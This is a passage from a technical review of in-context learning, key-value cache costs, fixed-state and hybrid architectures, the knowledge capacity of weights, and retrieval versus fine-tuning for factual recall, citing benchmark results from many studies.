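Xie and colleagues proved that this leads to the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows, provided the task is one of those behind the training text and the examples distinguish it clearly enough from the others. They also built a small artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and recurrent LSTMs trained on it learned in context. The theory specifies what a good model should predict, so it is compatible with several internal mechanisms.

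Whether a network recognises a known task or works out a new one can depend on how many tasks it was trained on. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. When the set was small, the network memorised the chains and used the context to identify which one had produced the sequence. When the set was large, it used an induction head to count how often each state had followed the current one in the context, which also worked on new chains.

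With an intermediate number of chains, the network first learned the general method and later switched to recognising chains it had memorised. Recognition needed less context but failed on chains outside the training set. These networks were tiny, but the results show that both of Brown and colleagues' possibilities can occur, and that which one occurs can depend on how varied the training data is.

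### When examples mislead a model

Prior expectations can also distort what a model infers. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 100, each with one of two meaningless labels. A straight line separated the two classes, and the researchers varied its angle.

The model did best when the line ran along one of the axes or along the diagonal, where the task is to tell which number is larger. With lines at 30° and 60°, its answers were biased towards the diagonal. These biases remained after 200 examples of each class.

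The order of the examples could override their content. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation, so it gave every pair of numbers it was asked to label the same label, even pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other one. Longer repeating patterns did little or no harm. An induction head could produce this failure, since it continues repeated patterns whether or not they are relevant.

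### Training data that produce the ability

Nobody designed GPT-3's training to teach in-context learning. To find out which features of training data lead to it, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled characters and a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or find it in the context. To test in-context learning, they gave new characters random labels.

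In-context learning emerged when the data were bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. It also required many characters, each rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memory in the weights. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could differ between sequences but stayed the same within each one. Language has similar properties, since a rare name often recurs within one document and a word's meaning can depend on the text around it.

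Most of these networks learned to use either the context or their weights, but not both. The exception was a network trained on data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural language. It memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones, but it never memorised the rare ones.

Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from these data, although LSTMs did when trained on Xie and colleagues' dataset. In-context learning therefore does not require a transformer, but a transformer can acquire the ability from data that are not enough for an LSTM.

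### What a token costs in the context

Text in the context takes up far more space than text in a file, because the model caches a key and a value for every token in every layer. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, one token takes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

The first 2 counts the key and the value. A 20-token fact takes about 2.6 megabytes in the cache, about 26,000 times the roughly 100 bytes it takes as text. A million tokens take about 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The cache for one user's conversation can therefore be larger than the model, whose 8 billion weights take about 16 gigabytes.

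Longer contexts also take more time. With full attention, the system reads the whole cache for every token it generates. At 3 terabytes per second, reading 131 gigabytes takes about 44 milliseconds. To process the prompt, the system compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the work of attention. The system can save the cache and reuse it for later questions about the same text. This avoids processing the text again, but the system still has to store the cache and read it for each new token.

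### Long contexts

A model that can accept a long text may not use all of it equally well. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, tested this by changing the position of the one useful passage among 20. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. It scored 56% with no passages, slightly better than when the useful passage came tenth.

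Later models became much better at finding one sentence in a long text, but many tests made this easy by using the same words in the question and the sentence. *NoLiMa*, a benchmark from 2025, removes this overlap. For example, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

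Lookup has continued to improve. In one test, a conversation of up to a million tokens contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at that length, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model can also fail when it has to combine many facts from its context. *Oolong*, a benchmark from November 2025, requires a model to judge many separate items in a long text and then count or compare them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores do not show the present limit. But small errors add up in such tasks. If a model has a 99% chance of judging each item correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of judging 100 items without a mistake.

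Learning from context may fail partly because of how attention is divided among matching examples. Gao and Gao found that each head they studied gave a roughly fixed total share of its attention to matching examples, however many there were. If 60% of a head's attention is spread evenly over three matches, each gets 20%, but with 60 matches each gets 1%. This does no harm when all the matches carry the same label, because their contributions add up, but it could be a problem when each match contains a different fact that the answer needs.

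### Models with a fixed-size state

Some models avoid a growing cache by keeping a state of fixed size. The simplest version is linear attention. Without the softmax, attention's output for a query q is Σ v_i (k_i · q), which equals S q if

S = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

The model can therefore add each new v kᵀ to the matrix S and discard the separate key and value. The price is interference, as in the memory with two weights from the discussion of fine-tuning. That memory had to return 1 for key A = (1, 0) and −1 for key B = (0.6, 0.8). Linear attention stores both by simple addition:

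S = 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

It then returns 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, because each answer is mixed with part of the other. Softmax attention reduces this mixing. For example, if it multiplies the dot products by 10, it returns about 0.96 and −0.96.

The delta rule reduces the interference by first checking what the state already returns for the new key, and then writing only the difference:

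new S = S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here β controls the strength of the write. With β = 1, this is the correction from the two-weight example, so the state again returns −1 for B but only 0.04 for A. This time the write changes a temporary state and leaves the trained weights unchanged. The rule works well for replacing an old value under the same key, but it still disturbs facts stored under overlapping keys.

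State-space models also carry a fixed-size state forward, multiplying it by a decay factor at each token and adding new input. In Mamba, a well-known 2023 model, the current token influences how much of the state the model keeps and how much new input it adds. Decay makes room for new information but can erase old details. A state that keeps 99% of its content at each token retains less than 1% of an item after 500 tokens, unless the model learns to slow the decay when something matters.

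In a model with the dimensions used for the cache above, a state of 128 by 128 numbers for each head would take about 8.4 megabytes. That is the size of the cache for 64 tokens, and the state stays that size even after a million tokens. But at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be at right angles to one another, so beyond that number new facts must interfere with old ones to some degree.

No update rule can remove the limit entirely. A state of b bits has 2^b possible settings, so it cannot reproduce every text that contains more than b bits of information. The model also has to select what to keep before the user asks a question. A summary of a long conversation may keep the subject but lose a telephone number that an attention layer could still find in its cache.

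### Hybrid designs

Many recent models combine the two approaches. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has one layer of full attention for every three with a fixed-size state. In the 32-layer example, this ratio would reduce the cache from 131,072 to 32,768 bytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a million tokens. The full attention layers can still look up exact details, but the cache still grows with the text.

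Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMem*, instead placed a fixed-size state beside every attention layer of an existing transformer. Attention covers only the system's instructions and a limited window of recent text, and older keys and values are deleted. The state continues from one window to the next. Its update extends the delta rule:

S̄ = D S (forget)

ρ = w ⊙ v − S̄ᵀ (b ⊙ k) (erase and prepare)

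new S = S̄ + k ρᵀ (write)

In this version S is transposed, so the model reads it with Sᵀq. D is a diagonal matrix that shrinks old content, b controls how much to erase, w controls how much to write, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If D shrinks nothing and b and w are set to 1, this is the delta rule with β = 1.

A model may not use an added state, because it can get the same information more easily through attention. Liu and colleagues therefore trained LiveMem on tasks in which most of the relevant history was outside the attention window. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained only the added parts.

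LiveMem scored slightly lower than the original Qwen3-4B, 0.784 against 0.817, on single questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Both models worked under the same kind of limited context. When several of these problems were packed into one long input, LiveMem scored 0.587 against 0.336, because its state had preserved useful information that the original model could no longer access.

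Searching stored text still worked better than LiveMem for recalling details from conversations. On LongMemEval, a test of questions about long chat histories, a retrieval system scored 0.548 and LiveMem scored 0.302. On LoCoMo, another conversation test, they scored 0.405 and 0.314.

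## How much can weights hold, and what is better looked up?

A cache or datastore can grow as new facts arrive, but a model has a fixed number of weights, which limits how much information it can store in them. Researchers measure this limit in bits per parameter, which is the information a model has stored, in bits, divided by its number of weights.

### Counting the bits

It takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits to pick out one of 200 equally likely cities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this kind of sum to measure what models learned from biographies of invented people. They chose each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so one person's details contain

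log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

A model that gives the right city a probability of ½ still lacks 1 bit, so it has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits learned over all the people, along with a smaller amount for the names, and ignored the wording of the sentences.

In one study, models with 1 million to 500 million weights were trained on biographies. When each biography appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, the models stored up to about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Removing the feed-forward layers made no difference to capacity after 1,000 appearances, so attention layers can store facts too.

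At 2 bits each, a billion weights hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. That is enough for about 42 million biographies at 47.6 bits each. As plain text of about 330 characters each, the biographies would take up 14 gigabytes, while the weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Weights are therefore a compact store, and their main drawback is the training they need. Showing the model each biography 1,000 times, at roughly 75 tokens per biography, takes about 3 trillion tokens, whereas a datastore needs only one copy of each.

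Rare facts are the hardest to store in the weights, especially when mixed with less useful text. In one test, making seven-eighths of the training tokens junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Starting every useful passage with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, because the model learned to identify the useful text.

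A model may also be unable to use a fact it has stored. When each biography kept the same wording throughout training, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per weight. In earlier work, the same researchers found that models trained this way could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off. The average limit was 3.5 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights.

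The difference from 2 bits may come from what each experiment counts. A model trained on random sequences only has to memorise them, while a model trained on biographies also has to learn how the sentences work, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not count that knowledge. For facts written in ordinary language, 2 bits is probably the better guide.

### Can a slightly wider model hold far more?

If capacity is a fixed number of bits per weight, twice as many facts need twice as many weights. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They trained the model on each fact up to 40,000 times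 and searched extensively for the best training settings.

They measured the model's width d, the number of components in its internal vectors. The width needed for N facts grew only with the logarithm of N:

d ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 2 to the width d. The attention and feed-forward layers contain 12d² + 15d weights, so they also grow much more slowly than N. The largest dataset, with 49,920 facts, needed only 4,617 weights in these layers.

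That count leaves out the embedding table, which has a vector of d numbers for every entity and relation. Each entity was a token of its own, and there were three facts per entity, so the table grew in proportion to N. For the largest dataset it had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 weights. The facts contained 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. Dividing by the 4,617 other weights gives 152 bits each, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. Dividing by all the weights gives

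700,000 / 320,834 ≈ 2.2 bits per weight

Basareh and colleagues make the same calculation and report 2.04 to 2.19 bits for their six largest datasets, so their result agrees with the linear rule once every weight is counted. The exponential capacity of Hopfield networks has a similar limitation, since the stored patterns take up space.

A further experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the size of the table. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was much smaller and the model needed a width of 45. When all the weights are counted, the two cases come to about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per weight. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds when the number of facts grows but the table stays the same size. This is the usual situation in language models, which have a fixed vocabulary and build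 most names from several tokens.

The experiments show how much the training method matters. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of attention and feed-forward weights grew faster than the number of facts. In their full search, models also needed less width when some facts followed from others. For example, "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling" because the relation is symmetric.

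The number of weights also seems to limit how many facts released models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not know detectably more of these facts than older models of the same size. For models that activate only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number active.

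Running the same weights more than once does not let a model store more facts either. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built models that pass their internal vectors through the same layers several times (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). These models still stored about 2 bits per weight, but they were much better at combining the facts they had.

### The case for asking a database

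*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) proves that a model needs more weights to store a larger number of arbitrary facts, but not to look them up.

The proof for weights counts possibilities. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each setting gives one fixed answer to every question. To be able to store any database of a given size, the model needs at least one setting for each possible database. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, a person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to 31.2 bits. For n people this gives

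2^(bP) ≥ 2^(31.2n), so P ≥ 31.2n / b

At a realistic 2 bits per weight, storing each person's data takes about 16 weights. The bound applies to databases in which every combination of facts is possible. Real facts are often related, and models needed fewer weights when relatives in the invented data tended to share an address, birthplace and occupation.

Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer of at most eight layers that can answer questions by looking up the answers in any such database. Given the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", some attention heads detect the fixed words around the name, which show that the question is about a birthplace. The model writes the opening of a birthplace query, and an induction head copies the name into it. The database returns "Germany", which the model copies into its answer. The number of weights grows with the square of the number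 of attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, but does not depend on how many people the database contains.

This theorem assumes that the database always returns the right value for a correctly written query, that each kind of question has fixed wording, that the name in the question exactly matches the name in the database, and that the whole exchange fits into the context. These are strong assumptions, and a search through ordinary documents guarantees none of them. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find suitable weights, only that they exist. And the database still has to grow with the number of facts.

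In small experiments, models that had to memorise the facts needed about 8 more weights for each extra fact. Models with a database also memorised when there were few facts, but with more than about 1,000 they learned to write queries, and the number of weights they needed stopped growing. They could then answer questions from databases they had never seen, which models trained on fewer facts did badly.

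Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on up to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts made the models, particularly the smaller ones, less accurate at choosing sensible endings for short passages, as expected from the forgetting that other weight updates cause. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left this ability almost unchanged. But every answer then requires an extra query and a wait for the result.

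### How much retrieval adds to an ordinary model

Most real datastores contain passages of text, and most models have already learned many facts in training. Singh and colleagues studied retrieval under these conditions. They trained six models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model datastores of different sizes, built from text in the same collection that the model had not trained on.

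On nine sets of questions, they measured how well each model predicted the correct answer. They fitted this formula to the loss L, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ)·(D / 10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each question set. The first three terms describe a model without retrieval, which improves with size and training towards a floor of L₀. The last term is the gain from retrieval. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per weight gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine question sets. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so a model one-tenth the size would gain about four times as much from the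 same datastore, given the same training per weight.

The formula's average error was 6.3% on results left out of the fit. A version in which all models gain equally had an error of 7.0%, and a version with no retrieval term had an error of 9.2%. The formula was much less reliable outside the range of the data. When Singh and colleagues left out the 30-million-weight model and predicted its results from the larger ones, the error was 33%.

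In the median case, a datastore with one token per weight gave 91% of the largest gain seen with datastores up to 20 times that size. A datastore 20 times larger should contain the exact answers to many more questions, so much of the gain may have come from passages on the right subject that did not state the answer. This finding is therefore a poor guide to how large a company's datastore should be, since a question that depends on one page of a handbook requires a datastore that contains that page.

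Retrieval also helped when it returned text that the model had already trained on. For the three largest models, a datastore of training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain that new text gave. A model with 3 billion weights can store about 750 megabytes at 2 bits per weight, while 75 billion training tokens are roughly 300 gigabytes of text. Much of the detail therefore cannot have stayed in the weights, and retrieval makes it available again. The advantage of new text over training text was largest for models with little training and generally shrank towards zero as training increased.

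Retrieval was a poor substitute for training until a model had seen about 5 training tokens per weight. At that point, adding a token to the datastore helped as much as adding one to the training data. Beyond it, one datastore token could replace several training tokens. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to embed the datastore. With the 8-billion-weight encoder that Singh and colleagues used, embedding it took 12 times as much computation as training the smallest model, but only a quarter as much as training the largest.

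### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

Smaller models gained most in the probability they gave to the correct answer. But on all six sets of multiple-choice questions where Singh and colleagues could compare this measure with accuracy, larger and more heavily trained models gained more in accuracy.

The measures can disagree because a retrieved passage may also make wrong answers more likely. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong answer 2%. If a passage on the subject raises these to 4% and 8%, the probability of the right answer has quadrupled, but the model still answers wrongly. A larger model might start at 10% and 12%, and the passage might raise only the right answer, to 15%, which is a smaller relative gain but enough for the model to answer correctly.

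To find where the disagreement begins, Singh and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to 1. On five of the six question sets, larger models already gained more on this measure, before the model had picked an answer. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from competition between the answers. Larger models may be better at telling which answer a passage supports, but the experiment did not test this directly.

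Accuracy is the more relevant measure for anyone who wants correct answers, and by that measure retrieval does not make up for a weak model. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model must write its own answer, accuracy varied too little between conditions to support a reliable fit.

### Training a model to leave facts out

Ordinary training pushes a model to memorise every fact in its data, even if a datastore will later supply the same facts. Limited memory language models avoid this by keeping selected facts out of the training objective. The original version stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the model writes out a query to find it. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead stores facts as short pieces of text and searches for them using the model's internal vectors.

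To prepare the training text, software marks the words that state a fact. In "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C", it might mark "−10 °C". The model is trained to predict the other words and to produce a special marker where the fact begins, but not to predict "−10 °C" itself. When the model later produces the marker, the system uses the model's hidden state at that point as a search query and copies the closest stored fact into the text. The model then continues from there. To train this search, Feldman and colleagues paired each fact with a question, such as "At what temperature does Zorvathine melt?", and trained the model to produce similar vectors for both.

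The models compared all have 360 million weights and were trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives scores out of 100 on three sets of factual questions and on T-REx, where the model must complete factual statements.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no datastore | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 |
| Original limited memory design | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 |
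| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, datastore switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 |

Co-LMLM did about as well as the standard model on general tests of language understanding. On PopQA and SimpleQA, which ask about obscure facts, it far outscored a larger ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights and much more training. The larger model scored 24.0 on PopQA and 2.1 on SimpleQA, but it did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, with 45.1, and T-REx, with 57.2.

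The standard model had no datastore, so these comparisons combine the benefit of looking facts up with any benefit of not memorising them. Feldman and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and found that it complemented their method. The last row gives more direct evidence that facts had moved out of the weights. On T-REx, Co-LMLM without its datastore scored 19 points below the standard model. The other three tests are less informative, because the standard model answered so few questions correctly.

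A model trained this way depends on its datastore and still has to detect when to look up a fact. Forcing Co-LMLM to search before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it often failed to search when it should have. On PopQA, a version trained on more web text made most of its errors by retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused the right one.

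## Which method recalls specific items best?

Retrieval usually recalls new and obscure facts better than training does. Training can come close if the model sees each fact restated hundreds of times in different ways. Retrieval can do more harm than good on facts a model already knows. Most of the comparisons below test plain recall, with questions whose answers the source text states outright.

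### Popular and obscure facts

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, compared retrieval with what models had learned in training. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as "In what city was X born?", from the public database Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion weights up to GPT-3, without training them further. To test retrieval, they added one Wikipedia paragraph, found by a search, to the prompt.

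On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, larger models did barely better than smaller ones. A model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% correctly, and GPT-3 answered 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights and retrieval outscored GPT-3 without retrieval.

Across all of PopQA, retrieval raised GPT-3's score by 7 percentage points, but it also spoiled some answers:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
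|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

When retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the cause was usually a poor search result. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those where it introduced an error. These errors were most common on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could often answer without retrieval. Mallen and colleagues therefore made the system search only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system without a threshold.

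### Fine-tuning against retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with weight updates on facts that the models could not have seen. The researchers collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option multiple-choice questions from these passages. The researchers trained three models, each with 7 billion weights, for up to five passes on the original passages alone or with ten paraphrases of each. Retrieval searched the same collection.

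| Model | Unaided | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval easily outperformed fine-tuning, and combining the two gave worse results than retrieval alone. But the test suited retrieval unusually well, since every question came from a single stored passage that contained the answer. Training may also have stopped too soon, because accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases, up to the maximum of ten that Ovadia and colleagues tried.

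They also tested older knowledge with questions on five academic subjects from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, by at most 11 points. For anatomy, astronomy, biology and chemistry, the reported retrieval scores are the best of those obtained with one to five retrieved passages. No single number of passages was reliably best, so a user who had to choose the number in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

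Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, repeated the comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval on obscure subjects, using twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion weights. A language model wrote the training questions and answers from the summary at the top of each subject's Wikipedia page. Most of the fine-tuning trained only a LoRA adapter. One retrieval condition, known as oracle retrieval, always supplied the right summary. Another used the top result of an embedding search. The table gives accuracy on PopQA.

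| Model | Unaided | Fine-tuned | Oracle retrieval | Real search | Real search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 61.5% | 62.1% |

Accuracy was about 20 points higher with oracle retrieval, which always supplies the right summary, than with a real search, because the search ranked that summary first for only 59% of questions. The real search was still at least nearly twice as accurate as fine-tuning. Supplying three passages instead of one raised Llama 3's accuracy from 61.5% to 66.7%.

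The quality of the training questions mattered more than their number. A specialised question-writing model produced over 12 times as many questions as the prompted language model, but training on the smaller set worked better. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning did worse because weights store such facts poorly or because the training text was inadequate.

### Training on many rewrites

The strongest results for storing information in weights come from training on much larger amounts of synthetic text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each document, GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in it, then wrote new passages about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of source text and about 1.7 million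 per document. They trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through this text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting.

The model answered 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents. Its closed-book accuracy, measured without access to the documents, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered accuracy. GPT-4 scored 51.3% closed-book, so the smaller model had not simply copied what GPT-4 already knew about the documents.

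Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Yang and colleagues explain the slowing gains with a model in which the network knows only the links between entities that its training text has stated:

accuracy ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of links stated directly in the source, C is the further share that new text can eventually add, and μ_k is the share of links that are of type k. A link of type k has probability a_k of appearing in any one passage, so it is still missing after t new passages with probability (1 − a_k)^t. A link with a 1% chance per passage has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 passages, but one with a 0.1% chance needs 1,000 passages to reach 63%. Because the more likely links come early, each further gain takes more text.

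In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then writes training text in each of these ways. For one test, the researchers used the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions from SimpleQA. They generated about 4 billion words and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps. The articles made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million, so this came to very roughly 670,000 generated words per article.

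The table compares the results of both projects, including a test by Lin and colleagues on company financial reports. The third row gives the best result from each project's own method.

| Condition | Articles and books | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | 39.5% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Trained on the source text | Below 39.5% | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Trained on synthetic text | 56.2% | 66.3% | 26.8% |
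| Original 8B model with source text in context | 60.4% | 65.9% | 44.4% |
| Stronger model with source text in context | 86.1% | 90.6% | 57.4% |

On obscure Wikipedia facts, the trained model did as well as the original model did when given the right article to read. Training on simple paraphrases reached 25.7% with the same amount of generated text, and training on synthetic questions and answers reached 47.9%. Part of the trained model's success came from telling the text-writing model what kind of test would be used, but the trained model still reached 63.3% without this hint.

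The last row shows why this was an easy target to match. The original 8B model had no training in following instructions and often failed to use a document in its prompt. A 70-billion-weight Llama with such training answered 90.6% of questions correctly from the same articles. Comparing closed-book training with a weak reader therefore makes it look better than comparing it with a strong one would. The same applies to the articles and books, where the search found the right document for 99.6% of questions, so most of the remaining errors must have come after the search.

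Retrieval still raised the score of Yang and colleagues' trained model from 56.2% to 62.6%. The original model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so the synthetic training added about 2 points beyond retrieval alone.

### Larger collections and lost abilities

These scores come from small, selected collections. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, recall of the original facts fell substantially, although the larger set was less than 2% of Wikipedia. Retrieval also gets harder as a collection grows, but adding a document to a datastore doesn't alter the records already in it.

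Two changes recovered the lost recall. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold let the model learn more facts but damaged its existing abilities. Mixing in more ordinary training text restored those abilities and, unexpectedly, recall of the target facts. Lin and colleagues then rewrote all of Wikipedia into a trillion tokens, about 167,000 per article. An 8-billion-weight model trained on this text outscored the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

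A comparison that doesn't test old abilities can miss this kind of damage and make weight updates look better than they are. In one of Soudani and colleagues' experiments, updating all the weights of StableLM2 gave 25.7% on PopQA without retrieval, compared with 21.8% from training only an adapter. Given the right passage, however, the fully updated model scored 32.5%, while the original model had scored 76.1%. Full fine-tuning had taught the model more of the facts but badly damaged its ability to use a passage. Training only an adapter had improved that ability, raising the score with the passage to 82.1%.

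### New facts and old answers

In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested new and old knowledge together. Their system, which also includes trained memory modules, keeps new facts in a datastore of questions and answers. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest stored question, and a small classifier estimates whether the stored answer is right for the new one. If the classifier accepts the answer, the system copies it word for word. Otherwise the model answers without the datastore.

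The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, choosing 200 questions that each model answered wrongly and 200 that it answered correctly. They wrote the correct answers to the missed questions into an empty datastore and then asked all 400 again. Accuracy on the new facts rose from 0.5% to 99.5% with Mistral and 100% with Llama. Only one of the 400 previously correct answers across the two models changed. Llama had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, and the datastore replaced this with a date from an unrelated entry.

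By comparison, the model that learned twenty invented facts one after another through weight updates answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues asked about the new facts in exactly the words they had stored, so their system only had to find an identical question and copy the answer. They note that the test does not measure performance on reworded questions, and that a larger datastore would create more chances for a wrong match. The test shows that a datastore can take in 200 facts with almost no damage to other answers. Because they ran it only on their own system, it does not show how much better a datastore is than training on the same facts.

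Retrieval looks much weaker on ordinary question sets, where many of the facts were already in the models' training data. Lu and colleagues compared retrieval with further training on Wikipedia, as did Han, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Lookups to Lessons*. Each study averaged its scores over five question sets, four of which were the same.

| Method | Mistral 7B (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Lu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B (Han, He and colleagues) |
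|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.9 |
| Retrieval | 33.4 | 30.3 | 23.0 |
| Training with LoRA | 32.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 |
| Training all the weights | 30.5 | 32.7 | Not tested |

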